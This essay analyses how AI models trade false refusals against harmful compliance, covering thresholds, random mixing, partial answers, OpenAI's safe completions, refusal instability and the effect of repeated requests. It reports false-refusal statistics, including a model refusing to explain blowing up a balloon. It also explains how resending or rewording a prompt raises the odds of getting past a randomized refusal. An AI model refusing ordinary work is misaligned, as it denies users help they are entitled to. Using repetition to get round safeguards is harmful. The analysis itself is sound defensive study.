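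Random mixing works here as it does for value pairs because both rates are plain averages, one over benign requests and one over harmful ones. A fair coin toss between the two middle thresholds gives 12.5% false refusals and 75% correct ones. By mixing neighbouring thresholds, a developer can reach every point on the segments that join the four points, and these segments form the upper edge of the points' convex hull. Mixing thresholds that are not neighbours can do worse. For example, an even mixture of refusing only high-risk requests and refusing everything gives 52.5% false refusals and 80% correct ones, which is worse on both rates than always refusing medium- and high-risk requests.

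The curve can also have a dent if the model ranks requests badly. Suppose it ranks requests with alarming words above quietly worded requests that are more dangerous, and three successive thresholds give false and correct refusal rates of (5%, 60%), (20%, 65%) and (25%, 90%). A random choice between the outer two, using the one that refuses more 75% of the time, has the same 20% of false refusals as the middle threshold but 82.5% of correct refusals instead of 65%. Correcting the ranking is better still. The quietly worded group adds 25 points of correct refusals and only 5 points of false ones, so refusing it before the alarming group gives (10%, 85%), whereas a mixture of the outer two thresholds with 10% of false refusals has only 67.5% of correct ones.

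### Why only ties call for a coin toss

Singh and Khim (2021), in *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy*, prove a result about rules that choose between two labels, here "refuse" and "answer". It covers any performance measure that depends only on how often the rule is right and wrong about each kind of request, and that never falls when the rule corrects a mistake. For any stochastic rule, there is a rule with a single risk threshold that does at least as well. This rule refuses above the threshold, answers below it, and randomizes only when the risk is exactly at the threshold.

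An exchange argument shows why. Suppose that 100 requests each have a 20% chance of being harmful, another 100 each have a 60% chance, and a policy refuses half of each group at random. On average, it refuses 40 harmful requests and 60 benign ones. If it instead refuses all of the riskier group and none of the other, it still refuses 100 requests, but on average 60 are harmful and 40 are benign. A developer can keep swapping refusals of less risky requests for refusals of riskier ones until the policy refuses at random at no more than one risk level. Swapping requests of equal risk doesn't change these averages, so choosing among them at random is no worse than any other choice.

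Mixing two thresholds is wasteful when the requests between them differ in risk. For example, a policy that chooses randomly between thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4 randomizes its response to every request with a risk between them, so it will sometimes refuse a safer request and answer a more dangerous one. The mixture in the example with three levels avoids this because every request between the two thresholds has the same estimated risk.

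A coin toss at a tie improves the score under some measures but not others. With a weighted sum of help and harm, answering and refusing are equally good at the threshold, so randomizing changes nothing. Singh and Khim give an example where randomizing helps, in which a single input sometimes belongs to one class and sometimes to the other, and the measure is the product of two rates. For refusals, these would be the rate of correct refusals and the rate of correct answers. Always refusing or always answering makes one of the rates zero, so the product is zero, and a fair coin toss scores highest.

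They also give a numerical example in which the input $x$ is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The risk is 0 in the lowest third, 0.5 in the middle third and 1 in the highest. Under the same product measure, a threshold rule that tosses a coin in the middle third scores $25/144$, or about 0.174, while the best deterministic threshold on risk scores $1/6$, or about 0.167. A deterministic rule that refuses whenever $x$ is at least $1/2$ also scores $25/144$, because it divides the middle third in half by position instead of by chance, although Singh and Khim write that only a stochastic classifier can reach that score. A coin toss is necessary only when the policy can't distinguish the tied requests, as when many people send identical prompts. In the earlier ten-prompt example, one prompt made up a tenth of traffic, and a deterministic rule could not divide it.

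### Better information about the request

Random mixing can only reach points between those the developer already has, whereas better information adds points above them. Suppose that a follow-up question about the user's purpose splits the medium-risk group in two. The more suspicious part contains 3% of all benign requests and 24% of all harmful ones, and the rest contains 12% and 6%. If the policy refuses the suspicious part and all high-risk requests, it refuses 84% of harmful requests and 8% of benign ones. Without the follow-up question, random mixing that refused 8% of benign requests caught only 66% of harmful ones. New information cannot make the best available curve worse, since the developer can always ignore it.

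Singh and Khim also bound what a developer loses by working with estimated risks. Suppose the estimate is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, and the developer picks the threshold that does best on $n$ labelled examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting score falls short of the best possible one by at most

$$L\left(C\,\varepsilon^{\kappa} + 2\sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\log\frac{32(2n+1)}{\delta}}\right).$$

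Here $L$ measures how sensitive the score is to changes in the error rates, and $C$ and $\kappa$ limit how many requests are close calls. For any distance $\varepsilon$, the share of requests whose risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the best threshold must be at most $C\varepsilon^{\kappa}$. Errors in the estimate matter only for requests near the threshold. If the threshold is below 70%, for example, a request with a true risk of 90% is refused even if the estimate is 70%.

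The bound is loose. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root term is about 0.23, while the rates range only from 0 to 1. The bound also helps little if a noticeable share of requests ties exactly at the best threshold, because the condition can then hold only with $\kappa = 0$, and the first term no longer shrinks as the estimate improves.

### When a partial answer is best

A third response, a partial answer, can be better than both a full answer and a refusal if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the help. Suppose it gives a well-meaning user 60% of the benefit of a full answer and a malicious user 10% of the harmful capability. If harm again weighs nine times as much as help, its net value at risk $p$ is $0.6(1-p) - 0.9p$. Refusing has a value of zero, so the partial answer is better than refusing when $p$ is below 0.4. It is better than a full answer when $p$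 is above about 0.047.

With only two responses, the policy had one threshold, at 10%. With three, it answers in full below 4.7%, gives the partial answer between 4.7% and 40%, and refuses above 40%. The partial answer replaces refusals between 10% and 40% and full answers between 4.7% and 10%, so the policy becomes more helpful to some people and more cautious with others.

A model that chooses at random between complying and refusing can't match the partial answer. If it complies a tenth of the time, it does as much harm but gives only a sixth as much help. In general, if a partial answer keeps a share $u$ of the help and a share $v$ of the harm, it lies above the chord between refusal and compliance when $u$ is greater than $v$. If $u$ is smaller, no level of risk makes the partial answer the best choice. Partial answers are therefore most useful when the danger lies in a few details,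 such as exact quantities, and much of the benefit lies elsewhere.

### How OpenAI trains safe completions

OpenAI previously trained models to either comply with a request or refuse it, based mainly on the user's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues use a question about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance to show how this can fail. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details when the question was worded professionally, but refused a blunter request for the same details. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, withheld the details in reply to the professional version and offered general guidance and safer ways to help.

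The new method starts with examples of full answers, safe completions and refusals. During reinforcement learning, each sampled response $i$ then gets two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score $s_i$ is 1 if the response follows OpenAI's content policy, 0 if it clearly or severely breaks it, and an intermediate value for a borderline or minor violation. A response can earn a helpfulness score $h_i$ by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives and a well-explained refusal. The reward is the product $h_i s_i$, so a response with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.63 if its safety score is 0.7 and 0 if the violation is severe.

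A fair coin toss between a full but dangerous answer, at (1, 0), and a bare refusal, at (0, 1), loses its advantage when the two scores are multiplied for each response, because either outcome scores zero. A partial answer at (0.7, 0.7) scores 0.49, and even the poor one at (0.4, 0.4), which lies below the chord, scores 0.16. Singh and Khim's example multiplies the two averages instead, which would give the coin toss $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, more than the poor partial answer. OpenAI's reward can therefore select a response that no weighted sum of helpfulness and safety would select, and that a developer who cared only about the two averages would reject.

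Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe completions in two ways. They trained a pair of models that differed only in their safety training, using a setup similar to o4-mini's, and they compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other respects. The test prompts were about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. On a scale from 1 to 4, the helpfulness of safe responses rose slightly on benign and dual-use requests and by more than 1 point on malicious ones. More informative refusals could account for that larger gain without any more help with what malicious users wanted, because a bare refusal scores 1, safety education 2 and concrete alternatives 3. GPT-5 Thinking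 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged pairs of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The last column shows how often they found each model's response strictly more helpful than the other's.

| Model | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
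| Controlled pair, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models in the controlled pair were equally safe on these prompts, and the one with safe completions was about half a point more helpful.

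The controlled results are good evidence that safe completions improve on refusal training. They don't directly test whether the partial answers lie above the chord, because OpenAI didn't score full compliance and bare refusal on the same prompts. But when one model is as safe as another and more helpful, refusing less often would not normally explain the difference.

### Later work on three responses and false refusals

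Si, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Alignment*, make the choice among three responses explicit. Their model, PACT, gives each request a risk label, then uses a deterministic lookup to decide whether to comply, guide the user towards something constructive, or reject the request. For critical risks such as violent extremism, fixed rules allow only guiding or rejecting. For other risks, a company that builds on the model can change the action in its instructions to the model, without retraining.

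Each response's score is its helpfulness, from 0 to 1, made negative if the response is unsafe. PACT, which has 8 billion parameters, averaged 0.201 over several public benchmarks of safety, and 95.9% of its responses were safe. OpenAI's much larger open model gpt-oss-120b was safe 97.6% of the time but averaged only 0.154, because it gave almost no help of any kind on two benchmarks of harmful requests. However, an earlier model that always tries to respond constructively scored about the same as PACT, at 0.205. The benefit on these benchmarks therefore seems to come from guiding users instead of refusing their requests, and the label lookup mainly adds control.

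A fully helpful but dangerous answer scores −1 under Si and colleagues' measure and zero under OpenAI's reward. A completely unhelpful refusal scores zero under both. Because OpenAI's reward scores these two responses equally, its method relies on informative refusals earning some credit for helpfulness.

Developers can also reduce false refusals by changing the training examples. *Refuse without Refusal* splits the usual refusal into a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale that explains the danger. The paper fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and varied only the form of the safety responses. Models trained on both parts tended to react to surface features. For example, one refused to explain how to blow up a balloon.

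| Model and training responses | Complies with benign requests (XSTest) | Complies with harmful requests (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, statement and rationale | 39% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rationale only | 71% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B, statement and rationale | 49% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, rationale only | 75% | 6% |

Harmful compliance rose a little, but the result was far better than random mixing would have achieved. A developer would have to switch 52% of the time to a policy that answers everything to raise the first Llama model's compliance with benign requests from 39% to 71%. The mixture would then comply with about 53% of harmful requests, instead of 6%. A better threshold for the first model might have achieved some of the same gain, but this comparison doesn't test that.

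The Llama model complied with 80% of the benign XSTest requests when the rationale named the specific activity that made the request dangerous, compared with 66% when the rationale referred only to "this kind of behavior" or similar. This fits the idea that better information about a request, or better use of it, raises the whole trade-off curve.

### How often refusals change between samples

The policies described so far refuse according to a rule, but a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often this happens for 876 harmful requests from the public collections AdvBench and HarmBench. Larsen generated responses from four small open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each, for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each one as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.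 The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the five responses at one temperature did not all get the same label.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Hardware effects can change the text even at temperature 0, where the models decode greedily. Qwen 2.5 gave identical responses across all five seeds for only 17.6% of prompts.

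Some of the flips occur because the judge, Claude, labels identical responses differently. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical greedy responses to each of 154 prompts, and Claude gave mixed labels on 9 of these prompts, so at least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0 were judge noise. If Claude were equally inconsistent on the other prompts, judge noise would account for about 51 of the 81 flips, though nobody has measured this. For Llama 3.1, Claude gave mixed labels on only 1 of 643 such prompts.

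A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with Claude on 89.1% of the responses that both labelled. When Larsen kept only the responses on which they agreed, the share of prompts with any flip across all temperatures fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This suggests that much of the instability is real, although both judges could mislabel the same response.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also checked how often the label of a single response matches the majority label of several responses. Across all temperatures, one response matched the majority of 20 for 92.5% of prompts. At a fixed temperature, one response matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because the single response is one of those used to determine the majority.

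More recent models show a similar weakness at higher temperatures. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B, on 2,650 prompts. For prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding, an average of 91.9% of responses sampled at a temperature of 2.0 were still coherent refusals, with a range of 84.0% to 97.9% across models. This shows that the effect isn't limited to older models, although it isn't an exact replication because Howard and colleagues used higher temperatures, different judges and a mixture of harmful and benign prompts.

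Sampling produces such flips whenever training leaves some probability on both responses, which it usually does, so they are not evidence that a developer chose to mix refusal and compliance, or that the mixture is efficient. An efficient mixture would randomize only among requests tied at the threshold, with probabilities the developer had set to reach a particular trade-off. Larsen tested only harmful requests, so the results don't measure false refusals and don't show where any of the models falls on the curve.

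### Reading the refusal probability

A developer can use a model's refusal probability to decide whether it refuses, without sampling at random. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) add a marker to the start of every training response, one for refusing and another for responding, so the fine-tuned model learns to produce the appropriate marker before the text. For each new prompt, the system reads the probability of the refusal marker and inserts that marker if the probability is above a threshold $T$.

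If the refusal marker has a probability of 0.3, for example, the model always starts with it when $T = 0.2$ and never does when $T = 0.5$. The rest of the response can still vary, and the marker makes a refusal very likely but doesn't guarantee it.

An earlier forum proposal had the same basic idea. A model with a 99% probability of refusing will still comply in one sample out of a hundred, so the proposal suggested reading the probability of a special refusal sequence and refusing whenever it is high enough. The threshold could be lower for more harmful requests, for example 50% for an offensive joke and 1% for instructions to build a weapon.

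The refusal probability reflects how often similar training examples contained refusals, not the risk of harm itself. If a higher refusal probability always means a higher risk, thresholds on either one still produce the same curve, and the developer only has to find the right value of $T$ by testing. But if the probability ranks requests badly, the curve is worse, and changing the threshold cannot fix it.

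Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with about 10,000 refusals from the CoCoNot dataset, which covers unanswerable as well as unsafe questions. They then varied $T$ on 1,000 questions the model should refuse and 379 it should answer, and plotted correct refusals against false ones. A single trained model could reach a range of points on the resulting curve without retraining on different proportions of refusals. When the training data also included about 1,000 harmless questions that resembled ones to refuse, training with the markers gave a better curve than training without them.

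Models without special markers also have a refusal probability, but it is harder to measure. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) estimates it by adding up the probabilities of a fixed list of openings such as "I cannot" and "I'm not able". This method misses refusals with unusual wording.

Howard and colleagues' method works without calculating the probability. It first decodes greedily and checks after each token whether the text still matches a known way of starting a refusal. If the text stops matching, the system discards it and samples a response at the chosen temperature. If the text matches to the end, the system returns the greedy refusal. Across the seven models at a temperature of 2.0, this preserved 98.3% of greedy refusals and added only 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical time needed for other responses. At least 98.1% of the prompts that a model didn't refuse greedily still got ordinary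 sampling.

This method preserves mistaken refusals along with justified ones, so if greedy decoding produces a refusal to a harmless request, the user will get a refusal every time. It also gives the developer no threshold to adjust. Greedy decoding produces a refusal or an answer depending on which token is most likely at each step, and nobody chose that rule to balance false refusals against harmful answers.

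### What developers report

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that it chose a wider safety margin for Fable's classifiers, the separate systems that screen for dangerous uses, because the model is better at hacking. The classifiers will therefore block some benign or borderline uses while the company works on reducing false positives. This is a deliberate move along the curve towards more refusals of both harmful and benign requests.

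Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to vetted people and organizations. Vetting gives the company better information about who is asking. If two users send the same prompt and the company knows that one of them is a security professional, it can answer that person and refuse the other without choosing at random.

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from later the same month, reports what looks like movement along the curve. Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Of the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks, but it refused malicious requests least often.

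Safeguards can also hand a request to a different model. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered a wide range of biology questions sent to Fable 5, and that roughly 5% of ordinary queries triggered the safeguards. For a user with a harmless question, a weaker model's answer is usually better than a refusal, so handing off the request is another option between refusing and complying.

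False refusals by the models themselves can be much rarer than that. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 0.04% of harmless requests that came with plenty of context, as thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Random mixing could do little to reduce a rate that low, though there may still be room for improvement on borderline requests.

In these accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic adjust what a response may contain, how wide the safety margin is and who gets access. None of the accounts describes deliberately refusing at random. Such a policy could not be detected from the published rates, because they average over prompts. Detecting it would require sampling several responses to each prompt.

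## When the average is not what matters

A value pair is an average over many responses, but a user who sends one request gets one response. Suppose refusing scores (0, 1), complying scores (1, 0), and a partial answer scores (0.4, 0.4). Someone who wants the lower of the two averages to be as high as possible will prefer a coin toss between refusing and complying, because it averages (0.5, 0.5). But someone who sees no value in help that does harm, or in safety that helps nobody, might rate each response by the lower of its two scores. Both outcomes of the coin toss then rate 0, while the partial answer rates 0.4, so this person will prefer the partial answer. The preference depends on whether one takes the lower score before or after averaging.

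### Averaging before or after judging

Let $u$ be a utility function, which turns a pair of scores into one number, and let $R$ be the pair of scores for a randomly drawn response. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call the utility of the average, $u(\mathbb{E}[R])$, "scalarised expected returns" and the average utility, $\mathbb{E}[u(R)]$, "expected scalarised returns".

The utility of the average and the average utility are equal if $u$ is a weighted sum, but can differ if $u$ is nonlinear. If $u$ is concave, like the minimum, the utility of the average is never lower than the average utility, so judging a random mixture only by its averages may overrate it but can't underrate it.

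Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give an example of each standard. The utility of the average suits a company that processes large numbers of videos every day, because it cares about its average power use and delay. Average utility suits a patient who goes through a treatment once and cares about that one result. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) likewise recommends average utility when a user's benefit comes from a single run of the policy. A company that runs a chatbot is much like the video company, while many of its users are closer to the patient.

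Random mixing doesn't help someone who judges policies by average utility. The function $u$ combines the two scores of each response into one number, and a mixture's average utility can't exceed that of the better of its two policies. The extra trade-offs that make the achievable set convex are useful only to someone who cares about the average scores themselves, such as a developer with a limit on average harm.

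Anyone evaluating a conversation also has to decide whether one outcome is a single response or the whole conversation. Roijers and colleagues give an example with two steps, which earn (0, 3) and (3, 0), and a utility based on the shortfall from an ideal of (3, 3). The steps add up to the ideal, so their total has a utility of 0, but applying the utility to each step and then adding gives about −3. Similarly, a refusal followed by a full answer could look balanced over the whole conversation even though neither response was.

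Average utility over whole conversations is also harder to train for. Many reinforcement learning methods rely on the Bellman equation, which splits a policy's value into the immediate reward and the value of what follows. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* explains that a nonlinear utility of the total rewards doesn't split this way. The usual remedy is to let the policy take account of the rewards received so far.

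### Policies that the Pareto front leaves out

The Pareto front is based on averages, so it can omit the best policy for someone who judges single outcomes. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient who wants a balance between effective treatment and comfort, and so rates each outcome by multiplying the two scores. One plan gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chance, and the other always gives (0.45, 0.45). The risky plan has the better average on both scores, 0.5, but its product is always 0, while the safe plan's is 0.2025.

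Röpke and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions of outcomes. Let $F_\pi(v_1, v_2)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ scores at most $v_1$ on the first objective and at most $v_2$ on the second. One policy distributionally dominates another if its $F$ is never higher than the other's and its distribution of scores on at least one individual objective is strictly better. The distributional undominated set contains every policy that no other policy dominates in this sense. The convex distributional undominated set also leaves out any policy dominated by a random mixture of others.

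If the only alternatives are refusing and complying, a partial answer worth (0.4, 0.4) is on the Pareto front and is also undominated in the distributional sense. Adding an even mixture of refusing and complying removes it from the Pareto front. But no mixture dominates it in the distributional sense, because any mixture has some chance of scoring 0 on at least one objective and the partial answer never does.

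The distributional undominated set always contains the whole Pareto front. The convex version contains every policy that is best for some weighted sum, but neither it nor the Pareto front always contains the other. Röpke and colleagues computed the sets for randomly generated decision problems with two objectives, five of each size.

| Problem | Average size of undominated set | Share in the convex version | Share on the Pareto front |
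|---|---|---|---|
| 5 states, 2 actions | 13 | 96% | 40% |
| 10 states, 3 actions | 372 | 61% | 6% |
| 15 states, 4 actions | 639 | 53% | 3% |

The figures are approximate because the algorithm grouped similar distributions to keep its lists short. Even with this grouping, the largest problems took an average of 17 hours to solve. The Pareto front in those problems contains only a few of the policies that might suit someone who cares about single outcomes.

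Röpke and colleagues guarantee that the sets contain the best policies for people who are "multivariate risk-averse", which means that a gain on one objective is worth no more to them when the other score is high than when it is low. The guarantee does not cover people who judge policies by the product or the minimum of the two scores, because for them a gain on one objective is worth no less when the other score is high.

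Suppose the only two policies are coin tosses. The first is between responses at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second is between a good answer at (0.9, 0.9) and a useless, harmful one at (0, 0). The first policy distributionally dominates the second, so both sets leave the second out. But the lower of a response's two scores averages 0 under the first policy and 0.45 under the second. Someone who wants balance in every response, like the patient in the example, may therefore not find their best policy in either set.

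### Rare severe harm and many small harms

The right standard depends on how harm accumulates. Mertens and colleagues give the example of an employer who assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances each day for a month. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker gets an average dose of 17.5 a day and the next most skilled gets 28. The damage from a single day's dose rises most steeply at 25, so to limit daily damage, the most skilled worker should always do this task. But the damage from a month's total dose rises most steeply at 400, and the most skilled worker would receive 525 over 30 days. Sharing the task lowers that worker's total but gives someone else a dangerous dose on some days.

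When damage depends on a single day's dose, the employer should calculate the damage for each day and then average. When it depends on a month's exposure, they should calculate it for each worker's monthly total. When it depends on exposure over years, they can use the utility of the average, because daily variations even out. Mertens and colleagues argue that all of these time scales can matter in the same problem and that existing methods optimize for only one at a time.

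When an assistant causes small harms to many different people, such as by giving them slightly misleading advice, no single response matters much, the total harm is predictable, and average harm is a reasonable measure of it. If the small harms all fall on one person, the total for that person is more relevant.

A measure of average harm has to account for the severity of each response before averaging. Suppose that out of a million responses, one policy gives 10,000 with a harm score of 0.1 and another gives 1,000 with a harm score of 1, and all the other responses score 0. Both policies have an average harm of 0.001, so any limit on average harm either allows both or rules out both. But if the actual damage grows with the cube of the score, the second policy does 100 times as much damage as the first.

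*Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes average utility as naturally risk-aware. This is true only to the extent that the utility function reflects the risk. If a judge gives the same score of 1 to everything from a crude insult to working instructions for a weapon, averaging the scores in a different order won't distinguish the insult from the instructions.

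### When people ask again

Random refusals have a further problem, because a person who gets one can send the same request again. If the model makes a fresh draw at every request and complies with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $k$ requests succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and ten requests, this is about 0.65. With $p = 0.01$, it is about 0.10 after ten requests and 0.63 after a hundred.

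The average rate of compliance isn't enough to predict whether someone who repeats a prompt will eventually get an answer. A deterministic policy that always answers a tenth of the prompts and always refuses the rest has the same average as a policy that answers every prompt at random 10% of the time. Repeating a randomly chosen prompt ten times raises the chance of an answer under the random policy, but under the deterministic one that chance stays at 10%.

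Suppose that harmless and harmful users send the same prompt, and what matters is whether each person ever gets an answer. Helpfulness is the share of harmless users who ever get one, and harmlessness is the share of harmful users who never do. Refusing then scores (0, 1), complying scores (1, 0), and the chord contains the pairs whose two values add up to 1. The table gives the results for $p = 0.1$.

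| Who sends the request ten times | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Only harmful users | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Everyone | 0.65 | 0.35 |

If only harmful users repeat their requests, the value pair falls well below the chord. If everyone repeats them, the pair is on the chord, but at a much more permissive point than the developer chose. The developer could then restore (0.10, 0.90) after ten requests by lowering $p$ to about 0.0105. This doesn't work when only harmful users repeat, because a lower $p$ also reduces the number of harmless users who get an answer.

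More generally, if harmless users try $j$ times and harmful users try $k$ times, a mixture with helpfulness $H$ has harmlessness

$$(1-H)^{k/j}.$$

Only the ratio of $k$ to $j$ matters. When harmful users are twice as persistent as harmless ones, a helpfulness of 0.5 comes with a harmlessness of 0.25 instead of 0.5. If harmless users were more persistent, random refusals would do better than the chord, because harmful users would tend to give up sooner. A developer would need good evidence that harmless users are more persistent before relying on this.

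Partial answers are less vulnerable to repeated requests than random mixtures are. The partial answer with a helpfulness and harmlessness of 0.4 each lies below the chord, so a coin toss beats it when nobody repeats a request. But once harmful users are about 1.8 times as persistent as harmless ones, a mixture with a helpfulness of 0.4 has a harmlessness below 0.4. The partial answer is then better on average as well, provided that asking for it several times reveals nothing new.

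These calculations assume independent draws and count only the first answer each person gets. They apply whether or not the developer intended to randomize, so they are also relevant to the refusal flips that Larsen measured under ordinary sampling.

A fixed draw, which the model makes once and reuses, avoids the loss. Ten identical requests then have the same chance of success as one, and the value pair stays on the chord. The model draws again when the wording changes if the draw is attached to the prompt, as with hashing, or when the user opens a new account if it is attached to the user. The formula for fresh draws then applies, with $k$ as the number of wordings or accounts. Attaching the draw to the combination of user and prompt is weaker than attaching it to the user alone, because changing either one brings a new draw.

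A deterministic policy that refuses requests above a certain risk makes no random draw, so a user gains nothing by sending the same request again. Rewording the request may still change the policy's estimate of the risk.

### When people cannot adapt to every version

Randomness can also make a rule harder to exploit. Strategic classification is the study of rules for people who change how they appear to pass, such as students who retake an admissions test without becoming better students. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a small example in which half of the applicants are qualified and have a feature value of 2, while the rest are unqualified and have a value of 1. The burden of changing a 1 into a 2 is half the value of being accepted.

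If a deterministic rule accepts only applicants with a 2, every unqualified applicant makes the change and gets in. The rule is then right about half of the applicants, and no other deterministic rule does better. Suppose instead that the rule always accepts a 2 and accepts a 1 with probability 0.5. The change then raises an applicant's chance by 0.5, which is no more than it costs, so nobody has a reason to make it. This rule is right about all the qualified applicants and half of the unqualified ones, for an accuracy of 0.75.

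Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, state more general conditions under which a random rule beats every deterministic one:

- Even the best deterministic rule makes some mistakes after people have adapted to it.
- At least two deterministic rules are equally good, and no way of adapting is a best response to both.

They argue that people who face an even mixture of the two rules can't adapt fully to both, so at least one rule makes fewer mistakes than it would alone. They conclude that the mixture is more accurate than either rule.

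The proof also assumes that a rule makes fewer mistakes when people fail to adapt to it, which may be false if many of them deserve to pass. Suppose that 90% of applicants are qualified, and each of two rules requires a different certificate that costs three quarters of what acceptance is worth. Under either rule alone, everyone buys the certificate and gets in, so the rule is wrong for 10% of applicants. Under an even mixture, a certificate works only half the time and isn't worth buying, so nobody gets in and the mixture is wrong for 90%. No mixture of these rules has an error rate below 10%, although the example meets both conditions.

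This matters for refusals because harmless users adapt too. A nurse whose question about a dose is refused may explain why she needs to know. If an unpredictable policy makes such explanations less worthwhile, it may discourage the people it should help.

The condition about mistakes fits refusal well, since harmless and harmful users sometimes send the same message. The condition about two rules is plausible if a developer has two equally good safety systems that use different features of a request. But in the models, each person adapts once and then faces one decision, whereas a user of an assistant can usually try again.

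In Braverman and Garg's example, unqualified applicants who could apply repeatedly could eventually be accepted without changing anything. If everyone had two attempts, accuracy would fall from 0.75 to 0.625, and with ten it would be almost exactly 0.5, the same as for a deterministic rule. Fixing the draw would prevent this, but people could then find out by trial which rule applied to them and adapt to it.

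Another difference is how much effort adapting takes. If changing a 1 into a 2 takes effort equal to a share $c$ of the value of acceptance, the best random rule in this example has an accuracy of $(1+c)/2$. Rewording a prompt usually takes very little effort, and at $c = 0.05$ the accuracy is only 0.525. The models fit better when a developer decides who gets access to a less restricted system, because applying takes effort and the developer can limit how often people apply.

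The developer must also stick to the random rule. Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a random rule is more accurate than every deterministic one, the decision-maker could do even better by abandoning it after people have responded. In the example, everyone has kept their true feature value, so accepting only those with a 2 would now classify everyone correctly. But if people expect this, they will go back to changing their features.

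Braverman and Garg suggest making the features noisier instead, because it is easier to commit to having less information than to ignoring information one has. They give cases where a deterministic rule is more accurate with noisy features than with exact ones. These cases are an exception to the earlier result that better information can't worsen the best available trade-off, because that result holds only if people don't change their behaviour in response to the rule.

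### Same result or same chance

In *Divide and Conquer*, Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) present a later method for finding deterministic policies. They note that people often prefer such policies for their safety, accountability or interpretability. They accept that a stochastic policy may have better averages, but point out that it may also have catastrophic outcomes.

Random mixing makes a refusal harder to account for. If a user complains, a developer with a deterministic policy can send the prompt again, get the same refusal and look for its cause. If the policy is drawn at random for each response, the model may answer the same prompt the next time, and chance may be the only explanation for the difference. Recording the random number would make the decision reproducible, but it wouldn't give the user a better reason. A company that builds a product on the model also needs to know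 how it will respond to a given prompt.

Deterministic policies can also reach intermediate trade-offs. The earlier 2024 version of *Divide and Conquer* describes an agent that can either collect or deliver at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, always collecting has a value of (30, 0) and always delivering has a value of (0, 30). A deterministic agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two, which has a value of about (15.8, 14.2) and lies on the chord between those two points. *Deterministic Pareto-Optimal Policy Synthesis for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Joshi, Lauffer and Seshia, 2026) presents a method that finds an approximately Pareto-optimal deterministic policy for any preference between the objectives.

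Alternation is less attractive for refusals. If an assistant answered every second person who sent a certain prompt, the rule would be deterministic, but the people it refused would have no better explanation than if it had tossed a coin. Accountability requires a relevant reason for treating people differently, and a rule can be deterministic without providing one.

The law may also require identical outcomes for applicants with identical features, as Braverman and Garg mention. Geary and Gouk acknowledge that regulation may limit the use of random classifiers, and suggest that some of these rules may need rethinking.

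Treating people alike can mean giving them the same result or the same chance of it. If a model makes a new random draw each time, two people who send identical prompts have the same chance of an answer but may get different results. Equal chances are most valuable when there isn't room to help everyone. In the ten-prompt example, the limit on harm allowed the model to answer the seventh prompt four times out of seven. A random draw gives everyone who sends that prompt the same chance. A rule that chose among them by dialect could meet the same limit, but it would always favour the same people. Refusing all of them would also treat them equally, but it would slightly lower average helpfulness.

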